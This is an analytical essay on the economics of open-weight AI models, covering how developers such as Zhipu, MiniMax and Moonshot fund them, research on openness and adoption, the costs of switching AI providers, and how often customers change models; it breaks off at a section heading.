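Open models accounted for only about 4% of customer spending on OpenRouter in mid-2025. Hosts that had trained no models kept part of that money, and the developers still had to pay for their next training runs. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks that very few businesses have a financial reason to build open models, and that most that do build them act out of hope, principle or generosity.

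The commodity argument holds only if somebody keeps training good models and giving them away. If nobody can afford to, open models will fall behind, and customers who want something better will have to pay what closed developers charge.

### Selling a model that anyone can download

DeepSeek and Moonshot run their own models and sell access to them, competing with every other host. A developer knows its model best and can start selling access before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Judging by its reported valuation, Moonshot was taking in roughly $300 million a year in July 2026.

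A developer that keeps 50 cents from every million tokens has to sell 600 trillion tokens to pay for a $300 million training run. That is about two months of OpenRouter's total traffic at its August 2026 rate. Tokens that other hosts sell don't help cover the training run unless the licence requires those hosts to pay the developer.

Moonshot's licence for K3 lets it charge large hosts. If they sold the 600 trillion tokens instead and paid Moonshot 10 cents per million, it would receive $60 million. A higher fee would bring in more per token but make K3 more expensive and send some customers to models without a fee. DeepSeek's licence for R1 earns it nothing from other hosts.

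### When another product pays for the model

A company can also give a model away to sell something else. In a 2025 working paper, *Open (?) AI*, the economist Leisten worked out when this is worthwhile. In Leisten's economic model, as summarised in Jamison and Yu's *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), a closed developer sells access to its AI model, while an open one gives the model away and sells a related service, such as hosting. Opening the model can be the better choice if the service is profitable enough and outsiders build enough applications that need it.

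Suppose a closed model would earn its developer $10 from each of a million customers. If the model were free, four million people would use it, and one million of them would buy hosting from the developer at a profit of $12 each. The developer would earn $12 million by opening the model, compared with $10 million by keeping it closed. If competition from other hosts cut the profit on hosting to $5 per customer, the developer would earn only $5 million from the open model and would do better to keep it closed.

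Alibaba sells hosting for its Qwen models through its own cloud. Of the four large developers of open models that Jamison and Yu examined separately, it was the only one that clearly gained immediate revenue from openness. They estimated its gain at 0.62 for each developer who adopted a model, in arbitrary units, compared with 0.07 for Meta and 0.03 for Mistral. Their estimate for DeepSeek was 0.38, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

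Lambert thinks Nvidia is the one company with a great reason to publish models, because people who build on them buy chips. Publishing also helps Nvidia learn what its next chips need to do. The newsletter A Letter a Day reports that Nvidia is investing $26 billion in open-weight research and development. If Nvidia kept 70 cents of every extra dollar of chip sales, it would recover that investment with about $37 billion of extra sales, which is less than half its revenue in the three months to April 2026.

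Nvidia has also invested in Poolside, a $12 billion developer that recently refocused entirely on open source. Co-founder Eiso Kant gave an ideological reason for the change, according to Newcomer's *Soaring costs prompt fresh interest*.

Nvidia and Alibaba can keep publishing models that lose money as long as their other businesses benefit. They would stop if those benefits ended, however useful the models were to everyone else.

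### Services to businesses and public support

The French developer Mistral gives some models away and charges businesses for help deploying AI. It published Mistral 7B under a permissive licence, but the licence for the November 2024 version of Mistral Large allows only research, so companies must get Mistral's agreement before using that model commercially. On a scale of openness from 0 to 1, Jamison and Yu gave 0.75 to a version of Mistral 7B and 0.42 to the Mistral Large model.

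Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines. This work had a gross margin of 38% in the first half of 2026, compared with 25% for its API and subscriptions, according to Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). But installation fell from 85% of revenue to 13.5% within a year, partly because customers moved to the API. An API can serve new customers with little extra work because it doesn't need the staff time that each installation takes.

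Direct public support seems to cover very little of the cost. Companies listed in Hong Kong usually report government grants under "other income". Zhipu's other income was about $6 million in the half-year, or 2% of its research and development spending, and the company attributed the increase mainly to bank interest. Subsidised computing and investment by state funds would not appear under other income, so support of those kinds could be larger.

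### What Zhipu and MiniMax earn

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish their results. MiniMax's figures come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). They are an imperfect test of open models, because MiniMax earns 37% of its revenue from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo AI.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
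|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26% | 18% |
| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Loss | $308 million | $358 million |

For every dollar of research and development, Zhipu made 12 cents of gross profit and MiniMax made 7 cents. Anthropic's gross profit over the same six months was $13.9 billion, at least one and a half times what it spent on computing for research, training and free users. (That spending doesn't include researchers' pay, which the Chinese companies' figures do.)

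The revenue a developer needs to cover its research depends on its margin:

revenue needed = research and development / gross margin

At its actual margin, Zhipu would have needed $1.2 billion in revenue, about 8.5 times what it took in. MiniMax would have needed $1.7 billion, or 14 times its revenue. With Anthropic's 85% margin, Zhipu would have needed only 2.6 times its actual revenue and MiniMax 3 times, so their low margins are at least as big a problem as their small size.

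Growth might eventually end Zhipu's losses. If its revenue kept growing fivefold each year, its research spending grew by a third each year and its margin stayed the same, gross profit would cover research in under two years. MiniMax would need five to six years at its own growth rates, because its research spending more than doubled. Few companies grow this fast for long, and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot are cutting prices.

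MiniMax's margin has also slipped, and was 25% for 2025 as a whole, based on the figures in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). From 2022 to 2025 the company made a total gross profit of $23 million but lost almost $600 million, even excluding share-based pay and accounting losses on its financing.

Publishing weights has not stopped Zhipu from raising prices. Between January and late August 2026, its average API price roughly doubled while usage grew more than fortyfold. Zhipu also says the cost of producing a token fell by 80%. If the price and cost changes had applied to all its API work, costs would have dropped from 81% of API revenue in 2025 to about 8%, but they were 75% in the first half of 2026. Some of the changes may have come after June, and subscribers pay a flat fee whatever it costs to serve them. Zhipu's accounts for the second half should show how much of the improvement turns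 into profit.

### Investors cover the difference

Zhipu raised HK$4.9 billion when it listed in January and another HK$31.4 billion in July, according to *又募资近400亿，上市大模型“募资之王”还是缺钱，股价已跳楼* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet 财通社. By the end of August, seven weeks after the second raise, it had used all of the January money and about HK$11 billion (US$1.4 billion) of the July money. The July money it used was more than four times what it spent on research and development in the first half of the year, although some of it may have paid for computing in advance.

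In September Zhipu announced that it would raise a further HK$39.3 billion, or about $5 billion. It plans to spend around 60% of this on its next models and the computing to train and run them. But it offered the new shares at HK$714, down from HK$1,588 in a July sale, so it had to give up more than twice as much of the company for each dollar raised.

About $3 billion of the money Zhipu raised in September comes from bonds that mature in 2027. Holders can exchange the bonds for shares at HK$892.50 each. The shares closed at HK$740 on 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). If the price stays below HK$892.50, the holders will probably want cash, and Zhipu will have to repay about $3 billion while paying for another generation of models.

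MiniMax also funded itself mainly by raising money. It had $1.3 billion in June, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at the first-half rate, again excluding share-based pay and similar items.

Closed developers also make losses like these. OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026. On a similar rough measure, Zhipu spent about $3.10 in the first half and MiniMax about $3.50. Anthropic, also a closed developer, has reported much better results, and no open developer has yet published accounts that come close.

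### What developers might learn from outsiders

A company might accept losses on an open model if it helped improve the next one. Zhipu told investors that it needs the wide distribution of an open release to get feedback from real tasks. The economists Mark Jamison and Byoungmin Yu tried to measure how much this kind of benefit matters.

The study used monthly data from Hugging Face on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. It measured demand by counting how many developers had built on each model. It measured openness by averaging six scores, for the weights, the licence, information about the training data, information about the model's design, how easily others could adapt the model, and how easily they could run it.

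Their model of the market has two stages. The owner of an AI model decides how open to make it, and then outside developers choose which model to build on. The value of a model to a developer is

π = A·q + β·O + γ·q·O + α·p + λ·X + ξ + ε

Here q is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index (on a scale from 0 to 1), O is its openness, and p is the price of using it. X stands for other features, such as whether the owner has trained it to follow instructions. ξ covers the model's other attractions and ε covers the developer's own tastes, neither of which the researchers could measure. Each developer picks the model with the highest π, or none.

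Jamison and Yu estimated coefficients of 11.1 for quality (A), 6.5 for openness (β), −14.9 for the interaction between the two (γ) and −0.13 for price (α). These estimates imply that developers prefer better, cheaper and more open models, but that openness matters less as quality rises. The effect of openness is 6.5 − 14.9q, where q is quality, and it falls to zero when q is about 0.43. For a model with the median quality score of 0.17, raising openness by 0.1 would increase adoption by nearly half, relative to the number of developers who chose none of these models. For the best model in the data, which scored 0.575, the same change would reduce adoption by about a fifth. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for the best models because most developers can't run models that large themselves.

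In the other half of the calculation, the owner makes its model more open until

extra cost of openness = extra revenue now + extra value of a better next model

Openness costs a model's owner money because rivals can copy the model and customers can use it without paying the owner. Jamison and Yu found that extra revenue covered less than half of this cost. In their economic model, learning from outsiders has to make up the rest. Outsiders who adapt a model may publish their methods, their training data and the faults they find, which the owner can use to improve its next model.

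Having 100 more outside developers was associated with an estimated increase of 0.05 in the next model's score. That is a large gain, given that the best model scored 0.575, but the average model in this part of the data had only 24 such developers. The estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is only just statistically significant at a lenient threshold. A company with talented researchers might also attract more outside developers and make better models without learning anything from those developers.

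An open release can pay for itself through what the owner learns only if those lessons also help the owner more than its rivals, who can read the same published methods. Companies that download a model don't have to publish anything. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, as A Letter a Day reports, but Moonshot can learn only from what Cursor chooses to share.

A host sees much more of how people use a model, even if it hasn't published the weights. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu offered it on OpenRouter and a coding service under the name Ox-Alpha. The model processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, so Zhipu had plenty of evidence from real tasks before the public could download it.

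### How far the result depends on the calibration

Nobody can observe what openness costs a model's owner, so Jamison and Yu inferred it. They first assumed that each outside developer who adopted a model brought its owner 2.5 units of immediate revenue. They then looked for the cost at which owners who cared only about the present would choose roughly the openness seen in the data. Keeping that cost fixed, they re-estimated immediate revenue along with the value of a better next model. The new revenue estimate was 0.03, about one eightieth of their initial assumption.

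Ideally, they would have used 0.03 as the new starting value and repeated the process until the answer stopped changing, but this was unstable with their data, so they stopped after one round. The estimate for the value of future quality was 1,724 in the main result, which started from 2.5. It was 0.05 when they started from 1 and 3,449 when they started from 5. Future gains still made up most of the benefit each time, so the general finding is more reliable than the figure of "less than half", which shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

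Even the general finding depends on the assumption that a company can gain only two benefits, immediate revenue and a better next model. A company that opened its models to attract researchers, weaken a rival or please a government could therefore look as if it were investing in its next model.

Every model in the data also has public weights. Jamison and Yu compared models by how generous their licences and documentation were, so their results can't directly explain why a company would publish its weights at all.

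### Why a leading model is harder to give away

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares open and closed release. A company that publishes a model lets outsiders speed up progress, which may help its other products later, but it gives up immediate income from selling access. Customers will pay more for access the further the model is ahead of its rivals, so above a certain level of quality, the company does better to stay closed.

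In Habibi's data, a model with a 10-point lead in quality over its rivals was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. If half of otherwise similar models were open, for example, about 40% of those with such a lead would be.

Habibi's theory also predicts that medium-sized companies, measured by the share of possible applications they own, have the most reason to publish. A company with few applications gains little when the technology improves, while one with nearly all of them would have few outsiders to learn from.

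Jamison and Yu found that openness attracts fewer developers to the best models, which points the same way. Their estimate of a separate cost of openness near the frontier was close to zero. They think their adoption equation had already captured the effect, so they don't count the estimate as evidence against Habibi.

### Meta, OpenAI and Moonshot

Meta used to be the best-known publisher of large open models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Yet in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights. It still had its social networks and advertising business, so neither its size nor its main source of income can explain the change.

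Habibi's theory would explain Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed if Meta expected the model to be more competitive than its earlier Llama models, and so more valuable to keep. Lambert offers a simpler reason: giving models away to make a complement cheaper is hard to justify when competing costs billions of dollars. Newcomer also reports that worries about security and the business model have discouraged companies from releasing models openly. If Meta mainly wanted to protect a lead, it could publish its models once rivals had overtaken them, because exclusive access would then be worth little. If it was mainly worried about security, it would have reason to keep even its old models closed.

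OpenAI's conduct fits Habibi's theory better. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, two models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, while keeping its best models closed. Lambert lists the larger one among models that balance performance and price well for people running AI on their own machines. OpenAI could compete for those users without giving away the models its paying customers wanted most.

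Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3 is harder to explain, because it could already sell the model at close to the price of a leading closed one. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at release, third overall and about level with Claude Opus 4.8, according to Taboga. Running the index's tests with K3 cost only 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Although Moonshot was near the frontier, it had no lead over Anthropic or OpenAI to protect, and publishing the weights let it reach companies that would refuse to use a Chinese API. Lambert points out that a good open model can win many users without marketing campaigns or contracts with large companies. Moonshot also kept some of the advantages of a closed model by restricting large hosts, so K3 is only a partial exception to Habibi's theory.

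### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be an open developer whose profits on each model paid for the next, over several generations. If G is the gross profit from a model and F is the full cost of developing one, including staff and failed experiments, the developer would need

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ ≥ F₂ + F₃ + … + Fₙ₊₁

One profitable year wouldn't show that a company can pay for its next open model, because it can make a profit by putting off its next big training run. It is also hard to separate one generation of models from another in a company's accounts. Zhipu released six versions of GLM in about eleven months, and GLM-5.3 was GLM-5.2 with another month of training. Two or three years of accounts would be a fairer test, particularly if they showed how much revenue came from models whose weights were already public.

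A profitable cloud or chip business can pay for a model that loses money, so profits at Alibaba or Nvidia would not show whether open models earn enough to fund the next one. Losses at Zhipu also don't prove that open models can never support themselves.

Developers could test more directly how much they learn from releasing a model's weights. A company with many small models could choose at random which ones to publish immediately and which to offer only through its API for six months. If the published models' successors improved more, and outside work accounted for the difference, the company would have a reason to publish despite lower revenue. If both groups' successors improved equally, the company could keep its weights private and rely on feedback from its API.

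## What it costs to change AI provider

Zhipu and Moonshot need to win customers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, and low prices won't be enough if moving costs more than it saves. But providers regularly retire models, so even customers who stay have to do some of the work of moving.

### What individuals leave behind

A regular ChatGPT user builds up a history of conversations and often a stored memory, a set of notes about the user that the service adds to later requests. Both are text, so another assistant could use them if the user could transfer them. *The Cost of Switching* describes the problem first-hand, after more than two years of almost daily use. The ChatGPT history could be exported, but Claude had no way to import it. Some suppliers now offer import tools that make the transfer easier.

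An interviewee in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for his hobbies because teaching another model about himself would take too much effort. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds," he said. He could tell a new assistant that in one sentence, but he probably couldn't list everything else Gemini has learned about him. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts, without testing it, that switching gets harder as people confide in an assistant over the years, and that a right to take their history elsewhere would make it easier.

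People may become attached to an assistant through repeated use more than through its memory of them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model remembered nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of earlier sessions, and the third group's model had their answers to a long survey. People's sense of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it knew anything about them.

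If that also holds over longer periods, users could form much of the same attachment to a new assistant within days. But we can't judge from five short conversations how much users value an assistant's memory of the past two years.

Some people also like the way a particular model talks. Taboga points out that equally capable models can be terse or chatty, cautious or quick to make assumptions. Users can't export a model's style when they switch, though they can ask the new model to imitate it.

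For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users why they chose their main assistant. Habit was rated lowest by Claude's users, at 3.3 out of 5, and switching costs were rated lowest by Gemini's users, at 2.9. Even these ratings are near the middle of the scale, so both factors seem to matter to some extent for every assistant. The ratings don't measure how much money it would take to make someone switch.

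### Rewriting and retesting prompts

A prompt is the text of instructions that an application sends to a model. Developers adjust prompts until a particular model gives good results, and the same words may work less well on another. The loss can be measured as

transfer gap = new model's score with the old model's best prompt − new model's score with its own best prompt

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well prompts tuned for one model work on another, using a set of programming problems. Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7% with a prompt tuned for GPT-5 and 79.5% with its own best prompt, a gap of nearly 11 points. GPT-5 scored only 2.4 points lower with a prompt tuned for Llama than with its own best prompt.

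A prompt tuned for one model can still be useful on another, even if it isn't the best prompt for that model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model raised another's accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. One model's prompt improved accuracy on all seven of the others, while the prompt that produced the largest gain on its own model lowered accuracy on five others.

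The software company Verint used Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month, and had to replace the model as it neared retirement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. Eleven models passed the company's internal checks. Two open-weight models from OpenAI then failed because they couldn't follow the output format Verint's software needed. The engineers rejected three more because they weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and one because it was slow.

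Verint's engineers chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work. This open-weight model from Alibaba was cheaper and faster than the old Claude model and at least as accurate. It had also struggled with the format until they added examples to the prompt. They tried rewriting the prompt for another finalist, by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original. Most of Verint's work therefore seems to have gone into choosing and testing a model. Casey and colleagues don't report how many hours this took.

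Tursio, whose software turns questions into database searches, had to do more rewriting. Its prompts passed every test on the version of GPT-4 they were written for, but only 97.3% on GPT-4.5 preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. In one failure, the newer models treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. More explicit instructions raised GPT-4.1's score to 100%. The first move took a couple of months, according to *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025). Tursio then built a set of 110 test questions from customers' real use, which cut the work to a couple of weeks.

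Tursio stayed with OpenAI throughout, so none of this came from changing supplier. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) shows why even an ordinary upgrade needs testing. Xu and Wu put 900 questions to three successive GPT models, 50 times each, and looked for questions on which the chance of a correct answer had clearly fallen by at least 20 percentage points. Depending on the upgrade and the test, 4.4% to 15% of questions showed such a fall, including on tests where the average score rose. On one test, almost all of the decline came from small departures from the required format, which a person might overlook but which can stop a program from reading the answer.

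The cost that ties a customer to its supplier is therefore smaller than the full cost of a move:

extra cost of leaving = cost of moving to a rival − cost of the upgrade needed to stay

Casey and colleagues say they have to change models roughly every twelve months because providers retire the old ones. A customer who has to test a replacement anyway can include other providers' models in the same tests, as Verint did.

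### Code, tools and stored data

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 3,931 updates that developers made to public software projects when a supplier retired a model. The table shows the median update for each kind of application. Retrieval applications search a collection of documents and pass the relevant parts to the model.

| Application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
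| Agents and tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Most of these developers stayed with the same supplier, so switching to another would probably mean changing more code. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of the hours spent, because a programmer can change a model's name in a minute and then spend a week checking the results, or skip the checking. Only 4.5% of the updates' descriptions mentioned a set of tests.

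Agents need more changes partly because of their tools. A harness gives the model a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it accepts. The list is easy to copy, but developers train their models to call tools in different ways, and a description that works well with one model may work poorly with another. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* adds that models differ in how much text they accept and how reliably they produce structured output.

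Changing the harness seems to do less harm. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code and two other coding harnesses. Switching harnesses usually changed about as many results as running the same one twice. But one harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. For some models, the choice of harness also changed the cost three- or fourfold, so teams should compare costs as well as results.

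Customers can't take cached prompts to a new provider, because the cache holds one model's intermediate calculations, which a different model generally can't use. Replacing them is cheap, though. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a 100,000-token document costs 80 cents to read the first time and 2 cents to read from the cache. If the new provider's prices were similar, a customer with a thousand such documents would pay about $800 to load them again, plus any storage charge.

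Saved conversations can be a bigger problem. Some applications keep their own copy of each conversation and send all of it with every request, so they can send it to a new supplier just as easily. Others leave the conversation on the supplier's machines and send only the latest message. Before switching, their developers have to copy out the saved conversations and write code to manage them. They still can't take any reasoning that the supplier kept hidden.

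OpenAI's Assistants API stored conversations in this way, and its closure in August 2026 forced developers to rewrite code instead of just changing a model's name. They had a year's notice, and only about 14% of the updates Kim found came after the shutdown. Kim estimates that 82% of updates came after the shutdown for all retired models together.

A company that fine-tunes (further trains) a closed model on its own examples usually can't move the resulting model to another provider. It can use the same examples to adapt another model, but it has to pay for the training and testing again. Open weights let the company keep the adapted model, but it still can't transfer the adaptation to a different model, because a LoRA correction works only with the weights it was made for.

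Some developers use "soft prompts", which are trained lists of numbers that take the place of written instructions. These don't work with a model that has a different design. *Don't Start Over* (2026) describes a way to train a converter for them, so companies may be able to avoid some of the work of retraining them.

### Permissions, reviews and contracts

An agent that reads email or changes files needs accounts, passwords and rules about what it may access. Taboga lists these as switching costs, along with tests a company has built around one model's behaviour. Permissions that are safe with one model may be risky with another. Moonshot has acknowledged that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, so a company might want to restrict it more tightly than the model it replaces.

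A security review can also rule out a cheaper model. Verint checked candidate models for bias, privacy, licence terms and where customers' data would be stored. It rejected many before testing how well they answered questions, some because keeping data outside the United States would have required expensive dedicated machines.

Staff have to learn the new system's strengths and weaknesses. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists staff skills, adapted workflows and security processes among the things that make switching costly. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the term "software production lock-in" to companies that build software with AI. Their finished programs may run anywhere, but their teams only know how to build and maintain them with one supplier's model and tools. Neither work estimates the cost, which probably varies a great deal.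 A team that has organised its work around coding agents has more to relearn than someone who asks a chatbot for summaries, who has little to relearn.

The cost of leaving a spending commitment early is easier to calculate. If a company has promised a supplier $600,000 over a year and leaves after spending $400,000, it still owes $200,000. This cost ends with the contract, so a company can plan its move for that date.

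### What shared interfaces can and can't do

Some economists and engineers think all of this is a minor obstacle. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that dependence on a model supplier is less binding than dependence on ordinary business software, because several suppliers sell comparable models and the customer keeps its own code. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will carry out whole migrations, including converting data and testing connections, which would eliminate lock-in that consists only of labour. Agents already do some of this work. In Kim's data, an AI coding assistant was credited as co-author on 43% of the updates.

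The code that sends requests is easy to change. According to tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, every major supplier now accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A developer may need to change only the address, the access key and the model's name, or just the model's name when using a router such as OpenRouter.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 and its main rivals have adopted, does something similar for tools. The owner of a tool, such as a calendar or database, runs a small program called an MCP server. The server sends the harness a list, in a standard format, of what the tool can do and what inputs it needs, and the harness passes the list to the model. When the model outputs a request for an action, the harness sends it to the server and returns the result to the model.

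Without a standard, a company with 4 harnesses and 10 tools might need 40 separate connections. With MCP, it needs 10 servers and 4 harnesses that support the protocol, and the company can change the model without rebuilding any of them.

| | What shared interfaces remove | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Most of the code changes | Replace features that only the old supplier offers |
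| Prompts | Nothing | Test them and perhaps rewrite them |
| Tools | A new connection for each tool | Review permissions and check how the model uses the tools |
| Fine-tuned models | Nothing | Train and test again |
| Approval and contracts | With a router, a separate account and bill | Review the new model and host, and pay any remaining commitment |

Shared interfaces save little work for simple applications. Kim's prompt-only projects needed a median of six new lines of code, and hardly any used a router or similar layer. Of all the projects, only 3% already had one. The median update was 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in those without, although Kim concludes that a layer makes the update smaller. Projects with a layer were probably more complicated to begin with, so these medians don't show whether it helped.

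AI agents could take over more of the remaining work by writing tests and revising prompts until the new model passes. Someone at the company still has to decide what counts as a good answer, and a security team may insist on its own review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also makes an exception for information that an agent can't migrate because the customer can't export it, such as a long history of use that makes a service work better.

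### When a move pays for itself

Suppose a company pays $50,000 a month for a closed model. An open model would cut the bill to one sixth, or $8,333, saving $41,667. But it makes more mistakes, which cost $10,000 a month to fix, so the company gains $31,667 a month. If the migration costs $200,000, then

payback time = $200,000 / $31,667 per month ≈ 6.3 months

The cost of mistakes is the hardest of these figures to predict, and the result depends heavily on it. If mistakes cost $30,000 a month, payback would take 17 months. If they cost more than $41,667 a month, the company would never recover the cost of moving. Payback is faster if the closed model is about to be retired and the company would have to spend $60,000 on an upgrade anyway. Leaving then costs only $140,000 extra, and payback takes 4.4 months.

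Suppose a better model appears three months after the move, and the company wants to use it. By then the company has recovered $95,000 of the $200,000 it spent on moving, leaving $105,000 to recover. If it had kept the closed model for those three months, it could have moved once, directly to the better model, for the same $200,000. Moving early was therefore worthwhile only if the second move costs less than the $95,000 saved.

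If the company has to start from nothing, the second move costs another $200,000, and the company would have been $105,000 better off waiting. If it can reuse its tests, its tool connections and most of its security work, the second move might cost $50,000, and moving early leaves the company $45,000 ahead. Tursio's experience suggests that a company can reuse much of the work from its first move. Waiting looks better if the improved model comes from the old supplier, because a company that had stayed would need only an upgrade.

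Large customers have more reason to switch providers, because the savings grow with usage while much of the work of switching does not. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### How to measure the cost of leaving

Each engineering report covers one product, and Kim used a much larger sample but measured code instead of time. Companies could record the hours and money they spend on each change of model, separating tests they can reuse from work they will have to repeat. They could then find the extra cost of leaving a supplier by comparing moves to a rival with upgrades at the same supplier for similar applications. To estimate the cost of lower quality, a company could run both models on the same live requests for a few weeks and measure how long staff take to correct each model's answers.

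An experiment on search engines offers a comparison for individuals switching AI provider. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, asked one group of Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% chose Bing. When the researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept it once they were free to choose. Those who kept it had underestimated Bing or needed time to get used to it, rather than being held back by the effort of switching.

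The researchers also paid a group to switch to Bing for two days. Nearly half of those who accepted were still using it two months later, and 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that switching costs are close to zero but that 34% of users don't think about the choice.

AI assistants store far more information about their users than a search engine's settings do, so the result might be different. Researchers could offer ChatGPT users different sums to use another assistant for a month, and promise a randomly chosen half that their history and memory would move with them. If that half accepted less money than the others, the difference would be the value they place on keeping their history and memory. If many people in both groups kept using the new assistant after the payments stopped, habit or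 a poor opinion of the rival had probably kept them from switching before.

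## How often customers change model or provider

Companies that buy AI change models often, but many of these changes are upgrades to a newer model from the same developer, such as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only switches to another developer's model, such as from Claude to Google's Gemini, show how strong a provider's hold on its customers is, because the original provider loses the work.

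### Popular models last a few months

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens that month, up from about 30% in September. None of the ten had been released in February. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually kept first place for only a few months.

The leading developers changed too. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, and Google's rose to just over 40% by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI took share from both with a fast, cheap programming model, Grok Code Fast 1. The lead among open models has also changed repeatedly. According to the investor Tunguz, MiniMax and Kimi models overtook DeepSeek around the end of 2025, and newer models from other companies then followed.

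But a developer can lose share without losing customers. Anthropic's share fell when xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 arrived, yet use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier trend. The xAI model was free in Roo Code, a popular coding tool, and seems to have attracted mostly new use. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew fourteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, so a model that began with half of all tokens and kept the same level of use would have ended with less than 4%.

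### New Claude models mainly replace old ones

To find out where a new model's users came from, Demirer and colleagues tracked use of the five most popular existing models for 20 days before and after a launch. If use of an existing model drops suddenly when the new one arrives, its users have probably switched to the new one. The method assumes that nothing else important happened at the same time and nobody forced users off an old model.

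Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Users later moved from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of companies using the two most popular older models fell steeply after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Those older models were probably also OpenAI's, because Azure offered few other widely used models.

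Google's launches looked different. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, seems to have added new use without taking much from other models. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew while use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 levelled off, but there was no abrupt shift.

The quick moves were therefore nearly all upgrades. Slow moves are harder to see in a 20-day window. Tursio took a couple of months to move between two OpenAI models, so a company that started testing Gemini on launch day might not have switched until long after the window closed. The levelling-off of Claude 3.7 could reflect slow moves, or it could be a coincidence.

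Demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly the same price, although an OpenRouter customer only had to change the model's name to upgrade. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a new model may take more work than it seems to, that users may have built their software around the old one, or that the models differ in ways that matter to them. None of these reasons ties a customer to Anthropic in particular. But if testing deters some users from upgrading to a newer model from the same company, it probably deters more from switching to a rival's.

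### Most companies rely on one model

Demirer and colleagues also had records of how much each company on Azure used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Over that period, the share of companies using a single model in a given month fell from more than three quarters to slightly more than half.

Most companies that used several models in June 2025 relied on one for more than 90% of their usage, although a substantial share used a second model for at least 15%. The researchers conclude that most of these companies were experimenting rather than dividing their work between models.

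These figures count models, not suppliers. A company that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o on Azure counts as using two models, although both came from OpenAI. A company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud counts as using one, because Microsoft's records don't cover use of Amazon's cloud. The data could therefore overstate or understate how many companies had a second supplier.

The figures also predate the growth of open models in 2026. Demirer and colleagues published a new version of the study that year in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Its abstract repeats the finding that leading models change frequently, but names only OpenRouter as a data source and doesn't mention companies' use of several models.

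Even an up-to-date figure of 90% would not show how dependent these companies are, because the other 10% could be regular work or a one-off trial.

### Early users stay longest

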